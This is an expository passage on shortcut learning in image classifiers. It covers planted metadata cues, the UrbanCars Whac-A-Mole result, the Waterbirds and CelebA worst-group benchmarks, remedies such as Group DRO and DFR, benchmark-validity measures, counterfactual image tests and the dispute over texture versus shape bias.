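| Baseline | at random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | equal numbers from each topic for each combination of camera settings | 0.166 |

They trained a new network on each set by CLIP's method. The stronger set consistently produced more distraction by camera type and the lowest semantic prediction accuracy. The weaker set tended to produce less distraction and had the highest semantic prediction accuracy. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern. These results are weaker evidence of cause than the JPEG results, because the three sets contain different photographs. Limiting each camera setting to 40 topics also changes what the pictures show, which could lower accuracy by itself.

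### Does removing one shortcut strengthen others?

Experimenters who plant several cues can also remove one shortcut and see what happens to the others. Li and colleagues did this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the images.

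The table shows how many points accuracy falls below ID accuracy when one or both cues mislead. Group DRO, a training method, concentrates on the group with the highest loss, so it needs labels for the cue.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
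| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the method had labels for only one cue, the loss from the other cue more than doubled. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. They report the same pattern for natural shortcuts in ImageNet, but the changes are small. For example, training on images with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton recognition from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images.

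Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite. They added a linear layer to a trained network and trained it to hide the JPEG setting from a classifier that was trying to read it. The numbers for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet show that sensitivity to other metadata also fell:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the JPEG setting | 37.3% | 31.2% |
| Predicting the resizing | 63.4% | 56.1% |
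| Predicting the camera maker | 23.8% | 19.4% |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Semantic prediction | 78.2% | 77.2% |

Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training had a similar effect and raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues say their result contradicts that of Li and colleagues.

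The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a simple model of the Whac-A-Mole effect. Like the linear models described earlier, it adds and subtracts weighted cues, and a positive total means a correct answer. The cues are independent given the label, and a cue that agrees with the label in a share q of the training images has weight ln(q / (1 − q)).

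In this example, a core feature is right 92% of the time and has a weight of 2.4. Each of two shortcuts is right 95% of the time and has a weight of 2.9. The table gives the totals for images where the core feature points to the correct label. Removing the background cue means training on images with random backgrounds, which reduces its weight to zero.

| Test images | Both shortcuts in use | Background cue removed |
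|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts point to the correct label | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −3.4 | −0.5 |

The classifier now misclassifies images where only the object misleads, which it used to get right. It gives the object the same weight as before, but the background no longer cancels out the misleading object. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the worst group's accuracy but can lower that of other groups. A wider gap in UrbanCars therefore doesn't prove that a network relies more on the remaining cue, though the network may do so. In the UrbanCars table, too, accuracy on images where both cues mislead improved whichever cue had labels.

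Alavi also tested real networks on bird photographs with two planted cues, a background and a watermark. Removing the background cue reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. In another experiment with eight planted cues, removing four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading, and none of those groups of images improved.

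The kind of cue probably matters too. A background and a fire hydrant occupy different parts of the image, so a network can ignore one and still use the other. Compression, resizing and camera settings all leave marks in fine pixel detail, so making a network less sensitive to that detail can weaken several cues at once. This would also explain why planting JPEG cues made the networks better at predicting resizing. It doesn't fully explain why adding blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings.

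Stojnić and colleagues did not test whether their networks came to rely more on visible cues such as backgrounds. Steinmann and colleagues point out that tests of known shortcuts can miss such a shift, because a model may turn to a shortcut that nobody has identified. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a training method for transformers, adds that a weak shortcut might even reduce reliance on a strong one, and describes how several shortcuts interact as an open question.

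### How strong such links are in natural data

Experiments with planted cues show how a network responds to a correlation of a given strength, but not how common or strong such correlations are in the photographs developers use. In UrbanCars, each cue matches the class 95% of the time, which corresponds to a V of 0.9 per cue. Stojnić and colleagues measured a V of 0.047 between compression settings and classes in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000 classes.

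Even these figures may be too high, because a finite dataset gives a V above zero when the variables are unrelated. By the formula above, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.03 in the smaller ImageNet and 0.04 in the larger one, unless the calculation corrects for it. The natural link between compression and content in ImageNet is therefore far weaker than most of the planted ones, and planted links of similar strength hardly changed accuracy on the original test images.

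Networks trained on the larger ImageNet dataset were consistently more sensitive to metadata than those trained on the smaller one, which fits the correlation explanation. But the two datasets also differ in size, classes and, somewhat, in how developers train on them, so this comparison can't isolate the cause the way experiments with planted cues do.

Another result suggests that correlation with the file settings is not the whole explanation. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on artificial images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. A linear classifier could still identify the JPEG setting from these networks' features 29.9% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training photographs. Networks may also pick up signs of compression unless their training makes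 them insensitive to it. The run with p = 0 would have done that, since it showed every class in all 22 versions, and this may partly explain why its metadata prediction was so close to chance.

The random sample of captioned photographs had a V of 0.255. This is not directly comparable with the ImageNet figures, because it describes combinations of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, while the ImageNet figures describe compression. It also covers only images that still carried a record of their camera settings. Many web images lose that record during editing or uploading, and the link between camera and subject may be stronger or weaker in those images.

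## Benchmarks that score the worst-performing group

Planting a cue at several strengths takes a separate training run for each strength. To compare many models and training methods on equal terms, researchers instead use the same training set for every model, with a known spurious correlation, label both the class and the cue in every image, and score each model on its worst-performing group. Such a benchmark tests for one shortcut, and the evidence is mixed on whether a good score carries over to other cues.

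### How Waterbirds and CelebA are built

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by using outline masks to cut birds out of one existing photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

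CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the cue is the person's gender as an annotator perceived it. The correlation between hair color and perceived gender comes from the people in the collection and was not introduced deliberately.

| Waterbirds group | Share of 4,795 training images | CelebA group | Share of 162,770 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
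| Landbirds on land | 73% (3,498 images) | Dark-haired women | 44% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% (1,057) | Dark-haired men | 41% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% (184) | Blond women | 14% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% (56) | Blond men | 1% (1,387) |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four Waterbirds group sizes but assigns them to the wrong groups. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land.

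Background predicts the label in Waterbirds much better than gender does in CelebA. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. On CelebA, a rule that calls every woman blond and every man dark-haired is right only 55% of the time, while calling everyone dark-haired is right 85% of the time. Gender is still useful because about a quarter of the women are blond but only about 2% of the men, so "dark" is a good guess when a man's hair color is unclear. Cramér's V, the measure of association from the JPEG experiments, is 0.87 for Waterbirds and about 0.3 for CelebA.

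### Average and worst-group accuracy under ERM

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on each dataset in three ways: with standard settings until it fitted the training data, with a strong penalty on large weights, and with a single pass through the data. The last column shows Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
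|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Single pass | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Single pass | CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the ERM network labelled every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on new images from the worst group was 60.0%. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked for similar images. Checking each group's accuracy on the training images alone would not have revealed this problem.

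The ERM networks' average accuracy on Waterbirds varied by less than 4 points across the three settings, while their worst-group accuracy varied by more than 50. In a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 63.7% for the worst group, and Kirichenko and colleagues later reported 74.9% for the same type of network. Worst-group accuracy under ERM therefore depends on the training settings as well as the dataset, and a new method's gain over ERM means little unless both were tuned equally carefully.

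In the Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so that the rare groups contain enough images to score. To estimate in-distribution accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. They also balanced the validation set, which developers use to choose settings, and could do this because they controlled how they made the pictures. They warn that with a skewed validation set, tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier.

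### Three remedies that double as tests

A network may score low on waterbirds on land because it relies on the background, or because those pictures are harder, for instance when a duck is difficult to make out among bamboo. Training on the same images with different priorities helps to separate these explanations. If the score then rises a lot, the pictures contained enough information to identify the birds.

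*Reweighting* draws images from every group equally often. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. *Group DRO* adjusts the emphasis during training. Its objective is

minimize over the network's parameters: the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on the training images in g

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss after each step, and scales each group's contribution to the network's update by its weight.

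Group DRO fails if the network can fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and minimizing the largest one changes little. This is why Group DRO scored no better than ERM on CelebA under standard training. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the perfect fit, but small groups still generalize worse. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,498, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

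*Deep feature reweighting*, or DFR, retrains only the last layer of a network. The rest of the network, called the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer adds up those numbers with weights to produce the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network with ERM, then replace the last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of held-out images in which all groups are the same size. To use more of the held-out data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

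| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting (Sagawa and colleagues) | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| ERM (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| DFR (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

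All three remedies raised the worst group's accuracy by 18 points or more, so most of the shortfall under ERM came from the training rather than the difficulty of the pictures. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. Some loss is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the cue usually helps.

These methods need group labels for the images, but the labels can be rough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick closely tracks gender in these photographs, and a developer who had not thought of gender would have had little reason to choose it.

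### Features a network encodes and features it uses

DFR can work only if the feature extractor has learned the core feature, because the new last layer uses only the extractor's features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it had, using a ResNet-50 again pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation, then tested it on birds against water or land and on the same birds against plain grey.

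| Training images | Worst group, water or land | Worst group, grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with a perfect link between bird and background scored 38.4% when the two disagreed. Against a grey background, it recognized birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced images. Researchers therefore distinguish between a feature that a network *encodes*, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from the network's internal numbers, and a feature that it *uses*, meaning that changing the feature changes the answer. The JPEG experiments rely on the same distinction when they measure metadata prediction and distraction separately.

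The last row of the table makes worst-group scores harder to interpret. A network trained only on grey backgrounds cannot have learned from those images that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored 75.2% on the natural backgrounds, about the same as the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery can lower the score by itself, which is a diversity shift and not a shortcut.

Removing a cue can also bias a test. Kirichenko and colleagues reused the composite pictures from the simplicity bias experiments, in which a handwritten 0 or 1 is joined to a harder image. Blacking out the digit might still affect the answer, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty half looks more like a 1. They therefore fitted a new classifier to the network's internal features, using data in which the two halves varied independently.

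Networks trained on images in which a digit always matched the label again relied on the digit alone, but the new classifier could still identify the harder half of the image with high accuracy when that half showed another handwritten digit or a piece of clothing. It was less accurate with cars and trucks, unless the digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images. So a network can sometimes fail to encode a core feature that is much more complex than the shortcut.

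Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out why the specialized methods beat ERM. A method such as Group DRO might teach the network to see birds better, or it might only teach the last layer to rely on what the network already sees. They trained networks with ERM, reweighting and Group DRO on six datasets, four of images and two of text, and fitted a new last layer to each on balanced data. On Waterbirds, they found:

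| Training method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's advantage over ERM disappeared once both networks had a new last layer. Across all datasets and methods, the remaining gain over ERM was at most 1 or 2 points. A new last layer did not improve the best Group DRO networks, which suggests that their weights were already close to the best available. It did help networks trained for too long with Group DRO, where the longer training had shifted weight towards the spurious feature without erasing the core one.

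On Waterbirds, the core features came mostly from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and it reached 88.2% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when the network was also trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, which include many of the bird types, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 56%, even with a new last layer. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. CelebA is better evidence that ERM learns core features from skewed data, since a network trained from random weights reached 86% there and a pretrained one 88%. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with composite pictures also used no pretraining.

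Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to selected features from all the layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A core feature that seems missing at the last layer may therefore still be present in an earlier one.

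The original network's worst-group accuracy shows how it will perform on that group if released unchanged. Its accuracy with a new last layer shows how much a developer could recover with little extra training, given enough images in which the cue and the label disagree. A network with 38.4% worst-group accuracy that scores 94% on grey backgrounds still relies on the background when deployed, however well it encodes the bird.

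### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

If worst-group benchmarks measured a general resistance to shortcuts, a method that did well on one would usually do well on the others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tested this with published results for 22 training methods from the SubpopBench library. For each pair of benchmarks, they correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies.

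Methods' results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their results on CelebA, and negatively correlated with their results on NICO++. NICO++ contains photographs of common objects, plants and animals in many classes, and its spurious attribute is one of six contexts, such as autumn, grass or dim light. In the published results, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. A ceiling effect on Waterbirds cannot explain this, because the methods' scores varied about equally on both benchmarks. The standard deviation was 6.2 points around an average of 78.4% on Waterbirds, and 5.8 points around an average of 37.8% on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the results published for WILDS, a collection of datasets from real deployments.

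Bell and colleagues do not explain DFR's poor result on NICO++. Its balanced set may be too small, because each group in it can be only as large as the smallest group, and a dataset with many classes and six contexts has many small groups. Rankings also change when researchers repeat the experiments. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, a method called LISA did best on Waterbirds, with 87.0%.

The usual response to conflicting benchmarks is to average them, but the average is only informative if every benchmark measures what it should. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements:

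- *ERM failure.* A network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power.* Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity.* A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do and differently from dissimilar ones.

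### Measuring difficulty due to a spurious correlation

Convergent validity requires a way to decide which benchmarks are similar. The strength of the association between cue and label is not enough, because a network may be unable to exploit the cue. A network that sees only grey versions of Colored MNIST can't use the colour, however well colour predicts the label. Bell and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on three things: how often cue and label go together, how easily the network can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the intended target. They capture all three with one number:

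K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X is the set of test images in the worst group, and Y is their correct labels. M_ERM is a network trained in the ordinary way, and M_RW is the same network trained with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size. P is the probability a network assigns to the correct labels. If M_ERM gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.20 and M_RW gives it 0.75, then K for that image is log(0.75/0.20), or 1.32. A large K means that giving the groups equal weight in training greatly improves performance on the worst group, so the correlation was the main obstacle. A K near zero means that reweighting made little difference.

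Statisticians call such a ratio a Bayes factor. The published values are so small that they seem to be averages per image rather than totals for a group. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, reweighting multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by 3.7 on Waterbirds and by 11 on CelebA.

Bell and colleagues found that K rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. K fell when they covered the backgrounds in noise, which makes the cue less useful, and rose when they covered the birds in noise, which makes the target harder to learn. They also built two new benchmarks with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds against urban or rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the cue. A simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance, so this cue is of no practical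 use.

The table shows selected results. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
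| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

To compute each benchmark's convergent-validity score, Bell and colleagues plotted the correlation between its results and those of every other benchmark against the difference in K, then fitted a line. The score is how fast that line falls, so a score of 0.41 means that the correlation drops by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K. They conclude that Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements and ImageNetBG meets none.

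Waterbirds has a stronger association than CelebA, with a Cramér's V of 0.87 compared with about 0.3, but CelebA has the higher K. This fits Bell and colleagues' argument that the ease of learning the cue and the target also matters. On NICO++, K is −0.47, so reweighting made the network slightly worse on the worst group. NICO++ is hard mainly for reasons other than its labelled contexts, so it poses a different problem from Waterbirds, and this at least partly explains why the two benchmarks rank methods differently.

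Some of these results call for caution. Animals vs. Plants, which Bell and colleagues designed to have no usable spurious cue, passes the tests for ERM failure and discriminative power. Unequal accuracy across groups can come from other differences between them, so neither test can identify a shortcut without the third, convergent validity. Waterbirds and Citybirds, which share the highest convergent validity, use the same birds in the same numbers. Their results are therefore almost bound to agree, which steepens the line for both.

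ImageNetBG fails as a group test partly because of how its groups are defined. It comes from ImageNet-9, a nine-class selection of ImageNet images that researchers made for studying backgrounds, but SubpopBench has no background labels for it and treats each class as a group. A network could rely heavily on backgrounds without scoring much worse on any one class than on the rest, so the failure is little evidence about whether ImageNet networks use backgrounds.

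Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset should calculate its K and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, choosing each time from the other benchmarks, and compared it with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Choosing by closest K gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, though the gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, it led to a method with 59.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 58.7% for averaging over all benchmarks. On MetaShift, it led to a worse method (72.3%) than averaging over all benchmarks (75.9%) or over only the valid ones (80.0%).

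K's main limitation is that it needs group labels, both to find the worst group and to train the reweighted network. Someone who does not know which cue to label cannot calculate it, and K detected the correlation less well when Bell and colleagues scrambled some of the labels. K is also specific to the type of network, so its values for image and text networks are not comparable. It was more robust to training choices, since its values under different learning rates and batch sizes were strongly correlated (above 0.9), and its values with Group DRO correlated at 0.97 with those from reweighting.

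Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, because its gender label is binary and records an annotator's impression. They argue that researchers should stop benchmarking on it, even though it passes their tests.

### When data are scarce and the validation set is skewed too

Almost all of these results depend on a validation set in which the rare groups are well represented. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly every method in this field uses group-labelled data to choose its settings, even if it trains without those labels. A hospital or factory may have few images, and a correlation in its training data will usually be in its validation data too.

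Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under those conditions. They used synthetic and real image datasets with little data and an extremely strong correlation between cue and label, which they left in place in the validation set. For each dataset, they made one version in which the cue was distributed symmetrically across the classes and one in which it was not. They compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods that rely on techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

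- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it from every image's features.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, changes each image just enough to alter the network's answer. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, then judges whether the correct label has really changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set under its original label.

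Delzer and Bender found that choosing a model and its settings became unreliable because the validation sets contained so few images from the rare groups. If the Waterbirds validation set, which has about 1,200 images, were as skewed as the training set, it would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and one image would change the measured accuracy on that group by 7 points. For a network whose true accuracy on the group is 80%, the standard error of that measurement would be about 11 points.

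Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose a developer trains 16 networks, each with a true accuracy of 80% on the rare group, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them gets all 14 images right is about 51%. The developer would probably select that network and believe it had solved the problem. Selecting by average accuracy avoids the noise but favours networks that use the shortcut, as with the cows and camels.

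Scarcity also affects DFR, because its balanced set can include only as many images per group as the smallest group has. Delzer and Bender note that a few images may not represent their group well enough to fit a good last layer.

Group labels are the other obstacle, because most of these methods need them and labelling by hand is often too expensive. Delzer and Bender therefore ran the methods that need labels twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. For every image, SpRAy calculates an attribution map, which shows the regions that most influenced the network's output, and then it clusters the maps by similarity. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut. In a demonstration on handwritten zeros, half of them red, the maps formed two clusters, one for images the network had classified by colour and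 one for those it had classified by shape.

Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy worked less well when features were complex or groups were severely imbalanced. Severe imbalance also makes a shortcut hardest to detect from average accuracy, so automatic labelling was least effective where developers most need it.

In the comparison, explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so independent replication would strengthen this result. CFKD has a practical advantage under these conditions because it needs no group labels and can create images for a rare group that has none, which Group DRO and DFR cannot do. However, it depends on a teacher who can judge each altered image correctly and an image generator that makes realistic changes.

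## Altering images to find which cue a trained model uses

A group benchmark needs photographs in which the cue and the label disagree. These are often rare, but a tester can make them by editing. To test a trained classifier of cows and camels, the tester takes a photograph of a cow on grass, replaces the grass with sand without changing the cow's pixels, and runs the classifier on both versions. The edited copy is called a counterfactual image. The animal's breed, size and pose are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a change in the answer. Worst-group accuracy does not control for such differences, so a low score on waterbirds on land may only mean that those birds are harder to recognize.

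### Changing one cue and holding the rest

Suppose a tester swaps the background in 200 photographs and the classifier changes its answer on 40 of them, 25 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points, although the swap changed 20% of the answers. The share of changed answers measures how much the classifier relies on the background, while the drop in accuracy measures how much that reliance hurts performance on one set of images.

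Pasting an animal onto a new scene leaves hard edges and mismatched light, so the test needs a control, such as pasting each cow onto a different patch of grass. If accuracy is 94% on the original images, 90% with a new background of the usual kind and 78% with the other animal's usual background, then about 4 points of the loss come from the editing and 12 from the link between background and animal.

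Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Noise or Signal*, built this control into ImageNet-9. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and musical instruments, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. In one version of the test set, each object has a background from another image of its own class, and in a second version the background comes from an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two, called the background gap, measures how much a model relies on the background, with the effect of the pasting largely removed.

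Xiao et al. (2020) found that networks could classify images well above chance from the background alone. In the worst case, when they searched for a harmful background for each object, a network misclassified up to about 88% of the objects it had recognized correctly. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

### Noise outside the object

ImageNet-9 treats everything outside the object as background. Salient ImageNet instead starts from the features a network has learned and has people judge which of them belong to the object. Singla and Feizi's original version covers 232 ImageNet classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extends it to all 1,000.

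They began with a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because the features of such a network are easier to interpret. For each class, they took the five features that best predicted it. Five paid workers looked at images that strongly activated each feature, with the active region highlighted, and decided whether the region was part of the object, a separate object or the background. They labelled the feature core or spurious by majority vote. They then used the regions where each feature is active as masks on many other images.

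The workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. One feature, which seems to respond to mountains, was core for "volcano" and "valley" and spurious for "ski" and "marmot".

The original Salient ImageNet measured reliance on spurious features by adding noise to the regions judged spurious. Singla and colleagues found several problems with this. Only images with a spurious mask could count towards the score, some spurious masks overlapped the object, and workers confirmed that a mask marked the same thing across many images for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. Their follow-up therefore adds noise to everything outside the core mask, which they first enlarge so that it covers more of the object:

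x* = x + 0.25 × z × (1 − c)

Here x is the image, z is random Gaussian noise, and c is the core mask, which is 1 at core pixels, between 0 and 1 at the edges, and 0 elsewhere. *Core accuracy* is a network's accuracy on these images. *Spurious accuracy* is its accuracy when c replaces 1 − c, so that the noise covers the core instead.

A network that tolerates noise well will score high on both measures, whatever cues it uses. Singla and colleagues correct for this with relative core sensitivity, or RCS:

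RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

where a is the mean of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap that is possible for a network with that mean. For example, a network with a core accuracy of 60% and a spurious accuracy of 40% has an RCS of 0.20. Another with 90% and 80% has an RCS of 0.33, although its gap is only half as large.

Across 42 networks, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. CLIP vision transformers, for which researchers have since made separate altered-image tests, scored lowest. Two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, differed by only 0.37 points in accuracy on clean images but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

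Singla and colleagues also trained new networks to depend on the core, using a method they call core risk minimization, which is ERM with random noise outside the core mask. In their best version, they left the noise out of some training batches and penalized sensitivity to pixels outside the mask. The table gives averages over four runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
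|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise and penalty | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

The ERM network lost 22 points when noise covered the surroundings. Some of this loss may come from the noise itself, which was absent from its training images. The improvement in the second row may likewise come partly from a general tolerance of noise, since that network was trained on noisy surroundings. However, such tolerance would have raised both accuracies, and spurious accuracy fell.

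A model is sometimes right to use the surroundings. In a photograph of a lit match, the flame may be so bright that it hides the stick. Workers would call the flame spurious, but it is good evidence of a match. Singla and colleagues designed their method to reduce to ERM on images without a known core mask.

### The dispute over texture

A mask around an object cannot separate its texture from its shape, because both are part of the object. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

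Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with randomized textures reached 81%, so the standard model's preference for texture came at least partly from its training images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how well people and networks could still classify the images. They concluded instead that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (the contours of small parts), not on texture. Newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those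 for medical images emphasized colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more heavily on texture.

The difference comes mainly from forcing a choice between conflicting cues. A conflict test measures which cue determines the prediction when two cues disagree, whereas suppression measures how much the network relies on a cue when nothing contradicts the others. A network can rely more on shape than on texture and still classify by texture in a conflict, especially if the edit weakens shape and strengthens texture. Style transfer can do both, because it spreads the new texture over the whole image and disturbs small contours.

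The invented numbers in this table show how that could happen. The network adds up the evidence for each class, and a class needs a total above 2.5 to outscore the others.

| Image | Evidence from shape | Evidence from texture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3 for cat | 2 for cat | cat |
| Cat with texture removed | 3 for cat | 0 | cat |
| Cat with shape broken up | 0 | 2 for cat | wrong |
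| Cat's shape with elephant texture | 1 for cat | 3 for elephant | elephant |

Judged by the second and third rows, the network depends on shape. The last row would count towards a texture bias.

The shape-bias ratio also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers on 100 images, its shape bias is 25%. A network that gives 2 shape answers, 6 texture answers and 92 others has the same shape bias, although it can hardly recognize the images.

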